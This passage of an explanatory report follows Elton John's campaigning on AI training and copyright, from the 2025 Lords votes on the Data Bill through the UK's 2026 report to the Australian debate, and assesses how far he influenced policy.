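The day after John's interview, peers backed Kidron again, by 289 votes to 118. Her new version, 49D, still required disclosure, but it gave ministers until six months after their own report on AI and copyright to present the rules, which no longer had to include enforcement. Kyle began his speech to the Commons on 22 May by admitting that he should perhaps have said more in Parliament about how much he cherished the UK's creative sector, according to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025). He asked MPs to reject 49D, and they did.

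In her next version, 49F, Kidron asked for less still. According to UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Motions to be Moved on Consideration of Commons Reason*, it would have required a ministerial statement on copyright infringement by AI firms and a draft Bill on transparency, both within three months of the government's report. A draft Bill is a proposal and places no duty on anyone. Peers passed 49F by 242 to 116 on 2 June. The Commons rejected it, and on 4 June peers voted by 221 to 116 to insist on it.

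That evening John collected the Creators' Champion Award in London at the American music magazine Billboard's first Global Power Players event. Bulletin's *Elton John among those honoured at Billboard's inaugural Global Power Players event* says the award recognised his campaigning on AI and musicians' rights. He spent most of his acceptance speech on the government's plans. In an Instagram post about the award, he said the Lords had just defeated the government for the fifth time, which is correct if the January vote is counted. RTÉ's *Elton John says 'we will not back down' in awards speech* quotes a post in which he wrote "We are not anti AI" and said they were not against big technology companies or Labour either.

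John's tone was friendlier than in May, but he demanded just as much. He wanted the Bill to guarantee both transparency and "an artist's full permission". He thanked peers for the amendment they had passed that evening, though it would have guaranteed neither.

All four of John's interventions came on the day of a Lords vote or in the two days before one. They brought Kidron publicity when she most needed it, but their effect on the votes is harder to judge. Between January and 4 June her support rose by 76 votes, and the number of Conservatives voting with her rose from 22 to 83, according to UK Parliament's voting lists. John may have helped to persuade some of them, but the Conservatives, as an opposition party, had their own reasons for defeating the government. On 4 June Lord Pannick, a barrister who sits without a party, suggested, without direct evidence, that ministers were holding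 out because the US administration wanted to protect AI companies.

The Commons debated the Bill again on 10 June and the Lords on 11 June, and it became law on 19 June. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *TDM and training AI models*, sections 135 to 137 of the Act require the government to publish an economic impact assessment, a report on the use of copyright works in AI, and a statement of progress on both. The Act does not include the opt-out model or require AI firms to disclose the works they use.

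## Campaigning after the UK Act, mid-2025 to December 2026

After the Data Bill became law, John kept calling for a duty on AI firms to disclose the works they use, which Parliament had left out. In September 2025, ahead of a technology pact between the UK and the United States, more than 70 artists, including John, McCartney, Bush, Mick Jagger and Annie Lennox, signed a letter to Starmer. According to Hot Press' *Elton John, Kate Bush and more top UK artists sign letter* (2025), the signatories accused Labour of repeatedly blocking attempts to make AI firms reveal the copyright material in their systems. The accusation was accurate, since ministers had opposed every version of the Kidron amendments.

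In May John had also said he was ready to take ministers to court over the opt-out model. They never made it law, which removed the most obvious reason to sue.

### The consultation results

Responses to the government's consultation were overwhelmingly on John's side. In December 2025, Booth reported in the Guardian article *ARTISTS SECURE SWEEPING SUPPORT FOR TOUGHER CURBS ON AI FIRMS* that only 3 per cent of respondents supported the opt-out model, while 95 per cent wanted either a licence for all AI training or no change to the law. Those who chose no change opposed a new copyright exception but were not asking for stronger copyright.

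The figures show how strongly the creative industries felt, but they are weak evidence of public opinion. According to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), most of the 11,520 responses reflected the views of rights holders and creative businesses, and many people had copied or adapted template letters from campaigning organisations. Officials read each response individually.

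Ministers had designed the opt-out model as a compromise, but most of the people it was meant to satisfy rejected it. It had little support among AI developers and researchers, some of whom thought it was stricter than the rules in other countries and so would not make the UK a competitive place to train models.

### The March 2026 report

On 18 March 2026 the government published the report and the economic impact assessment that the Act required. Ministers wrote that a broad exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". They cited strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and the speed of change in AI and in other countries' rules.

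International Business Times UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) slightly overstates the change in its headline. Ministers stopped preferring the exception, but they neither ruled out returning to it nor chose a replacement. As DLA Piper pointed out, neither document changed the law, proposed a change or said whether AI training was legal under existing law.

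The government's main difficulty was that it did not know whether a looser copyright law would bring much AI investment to the UK, or how far that investment would benefit the economy. It expected most AI training to happen in the countries with the most permissive rules, whatever the UK did. AI firms were paying for more licences, but they and the rights holders published so little about their deals that the government found it hard to assess them.

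Ministers accepted Kidron's main argument, that disclosure would help rights holders assert their rights. But they proposed only to develop best practice with industry and experts, and to watch how disclosure rules worked abroad, before deciding whether to legislate. Creative businesses had asked for mandatory standards, while technology companies had asked for general, industry-led commitments and, for the time being, got something close to that. Some respondents also wanted UK copyright law to cover models trained overseas, as Kidron had proposed in January 2025, but ministers offered only to monitor foreign developments and court cases.

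John's view that a machine has no soul is relevant to the part of the report on computer-generated works. UK law has protected these works, which have no human author, since 1988. Ministers proposed to end this protection unless someone could show that it was still useful, arguing that copyright exists to reward human creativity. If the protection ended, a company would have no composition copyright in a tune its software produced without a human author, but a songwriter who used AI as a tool would keep the copyright in her songs.

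### UK policy under a new prime minister

By August 2026 Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister. Keeley (2026), in *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI*, urged him to act. Keeley is a Labour peer, so the pressure came from the government's own side as well as from musicians. Kanishka Narayan became Burnham's Cabinet-level AI minister, but World IP Review's *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK's first Cabinet-level AI Minister* noted that his appointment came with no mention of intellectual property.

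The new government's clearest statement on copyright was its answer to a public petition. Phelan's *Protect creators' rights* called for a legal duty on AI developers to disclose the copyright works they train on, in enough detail for creators to find their own. This proposal was very close to amendment 49B. The petition passed 10,000 signatures in August, which required the government to reply. On 27 August the business department answered that a review of how creators can control their work online would cover disclosure, including whether a legal duty was appropriate. It repeated that ministers would not change copyright law until they were confident the changes would work.

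On 13 October, Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, to ask which minister and department were now responsible for AI and copyright. She also asked when the government would start the consultation it had promised for the summer on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's voice or appearance, and whether its interim report on labelling AI-generated content was still due in the autumn. She requested answers by 30 October. Murray does not appear to have published a reply.

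In early December, 5,000 performers signed an open letter asking for legal control over their voices and likenesses, according to Noizii's *UK Petition Launched for Personality Rights Protection* (2026). Copyright does not give them this control, which singers need because software can imitate a voice without reproducing a song or recording.

The courts had not settled the argument about training either. In 2025 the High Court rejected Getty Images' claim that Stability AI had infringed its copyright in the UK, and Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal the following year. The law firm Pinsent Masons did not expect the appeal to settle every question, as it explained in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. In December 2026 the law was therefore much as it had been two years earlier, and AI firms still had no general duty to tell songwriters which songs they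 had copied.

### President of the Ivors Academy

On 21 May 2026, the Ivors Academy gave John an Ivors Academy Honour at the Ivor Novello Awards in London and named him its first president. BMI (2026), which licenses his songs in the United States, said the honour was partly for his advocacy of creators' rights and "human creativity in the age of AI". Universal Music Publishing Group's *Elton John, Rosalía and Lily Allen honoured* (2026) described it more generally as recognition for championing songwriters and composers.

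BMI also wrongly called the honour the academy's highest. *Errollyn Wallen to receive Ivors Academy Fellowship* (Baker, 2024) describes the academy's fellowship as its highest honour. John had been a fellow since 2004.

*Elton John announced as first President of The Ivors Academy* (Marwood, 2026) describes the new presidency as an ambassadorial role for someone at the top of the profession who wants to support other writers. John represents the academy's songwriters and composers and argues for their rights around the world. He had previously campaigned as a famous individual, and the post allowed him to speak for a membership body, most of whose members have far less money and influence than he does.

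AI came up repeatedly during the ceremony. According to Glynn and Schroer, in *Sam Fender, Rosalía and Jacob Alon win Ivor Novello Awards*, John told the audience, "No matter what kind of music you write, it's yours, you own it." He urged them not to let people take it away, "especially AI".

Legally, this is only partly true, because a songwriter can sign a song over to a publisher, as John and Taupin did with "Your Song". A young songwriter who took John's advice seriously would need to read her publishing contract as carefully as any new AI law, because the contract may determine who can license her songs for training and how she shares the money.

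### The Australian campaign

John next took up the cause in Australia, where in October 2025 the government had ruled out a text and data mining exception for AI training. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had suggested changing copyright law earlier that year, and the creative industries had campaigned against the change. ARIA (2025), the Australian record industry's trade body, welcomed the government's decision and said artists and rights holders should decide whether AI firms could use their music, and on what terms.

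In July 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, went further, saying that no company should use Australian work to build or train AI unless the artist controlled that use, including the price. "Anything less, is theft," he added. John had used the same word about the British plan. *'Copyright Is Not Up For Negotiation'* (Jenke, 2026) reports that ARIA's chief executive, Annabelle Herd, took Albanese's statement as a message to AI companies to get on with licensing.

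By October, however, leaked slides showed that the Australian government was weighing an opt-out model after all. Rights holders believed that it was considering other schemes too. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), a group of organisations from the creative industries, wrote to Albanese on 2 November to object to three of them:

- statutory licensing, in which the law itself permits the use and requires payment, so that a rights holder cannot refuse
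- extended collective licensing, in which one organisation licenses a whole class of works, including those of people who never joined it
- licensing quotas.

The government had not published a draft law, so nobody outside government could say how any of these would work. The coalition argued that they would leave creators with a tiny fraction of what their work was worth and end voluntary licensing deals. It also accused the government of reversing its position within a month, although no facts had changed.

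About two weeks later, on 18 November, John sent a recorded message to the Aria awards in Sydney, whose first ceremony he had hosted in 1987. According to *Elton John urges Australia to protect artists from AI* (Stan, 2026), he told the government it had a duty to protect Australian artists. "Don't let AI use any Australian artist's work without full permission," he said.

He was supporting Not AI's To Take, a new campaign by music, film, television, publishing and news companies. The companies want AI firms to ask Australian artists for permission and pay them before training on their work. Several award winners criticised AI in their own speeches, and the musician Ben Lee told Guardian Australia the answer was simple: "pay us".

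Lee's demand differs slightly from John's. A statutory licence could satisfy Lee if the payment were high enough, but not John, because an artist who cannot refuse has not given permission. Such a licence would also be hard to reconcile with Albanese's promise that artists would control the price.

Guardian Australia, the main source for reports of John's speech, also backs the campaign. It had supported a lobbying event at the Australian parliament in March, according to ARIA's *Australia's creative and media sectors unite at Parliament House* (2026). That is no reason to doubt the quotation. The campaign warns that the changes could put a $70 billion industry and its 600,000 workers at risk, but those figures describe the whole industry, not an estimate of the income or jobs it would lose.

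The Guardian reported that the AI company Anthropic had proposed an opt-out model to the Australian government. Asked about the campaign's concerns, a spokesperson for the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, said that any changes would give creators control and fair pay. This does not rule out an opt-out, since British ministers had described theirs in similar terms. Stan expected a package of AI laws, including new copyright rules, in late 2026 or early 2027.

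### How far John moved the UK government

In March 2026, a BBC headline reported that the government had backtracked "after outcry from major artists", according to the listing in beSpacific's *Report and impact assessment on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. International Business Times UK named McCartney and John in its headline. The government did backtrack after the outcry, but this does not show that the artists caused the change.

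John's best-known intervention, the BBC interview in which he called ministers "absolute losers", came too late to explain several of the important steps. The consultation had closed almost three months earlier, on 25 February 2025, though his January statement in the Sunday Times could have encouraged some people to respond. The government had also promised its report and impact assessment before he signed the open letter of 10 May, and the Observer's report that Kyle no longer preferred the opt-out was already circulating four days before the interview. John may still have made it harder for ministers to go back to the plan, which they officially dropped ten months later.

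Ministers did not credit any individual campaigner when they explained their decision. That proves little about John's influence, because he had called one of them a moron and they had no reason to thank him. Still, the reasons they gave are plausible: a hostile response to the consultation, weak evidence of any economic benefit, and objections from some of the AI developers and researchers the plan was supposed to help.

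Other accounts give Parliament a larger role. The lawyers Berry and Huang describe the report and impact assessment as a compromise that followed the House of Lords' attempts to add copyright provisions to the Data Bill. Kidron led those attempts, and John publicized them.

Dinenage, who worked on the issue in Parliament, treats John as one critic among many. In ALCS's *Dame Caroline Dinenage MP* (2026), an interview with a society that collects payments for writers, she said she was struck by the "sheer depth and breadth" of creators' concerns, which came from people at every level of the creative industries and not only from stars such as John and McCartney. She had a reason to stress this, since ministers can dismiss a few rich musicians more easily than a whole workforce, but the thousands of consultation responses support her. She also thought the government was "no further forward"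 than it had been two years earlier.

The disclosure duty is a harder test of John's influence than the opt-out model, because ministers did not want it and had few reasons of their own to adopt it. He campaigned for it in May, June and September 2025, and more than a year later ministers were still considering it.

His influence on Australian policy before November 2026 is harder still to find. The Australian government had ruled out an exception 13 months before his message to the Aria awards. Pickard, in *Anatomy of a campaign*, credits cooperation across the creative sector, and remembers one caller after another ringing a Melbourne radio station to complain about the Productivity Commission's idea. Pickard works for APRA AMCOS, a music rights organisation that took part in the campaign, so he naturally emphasises the organisers' work.
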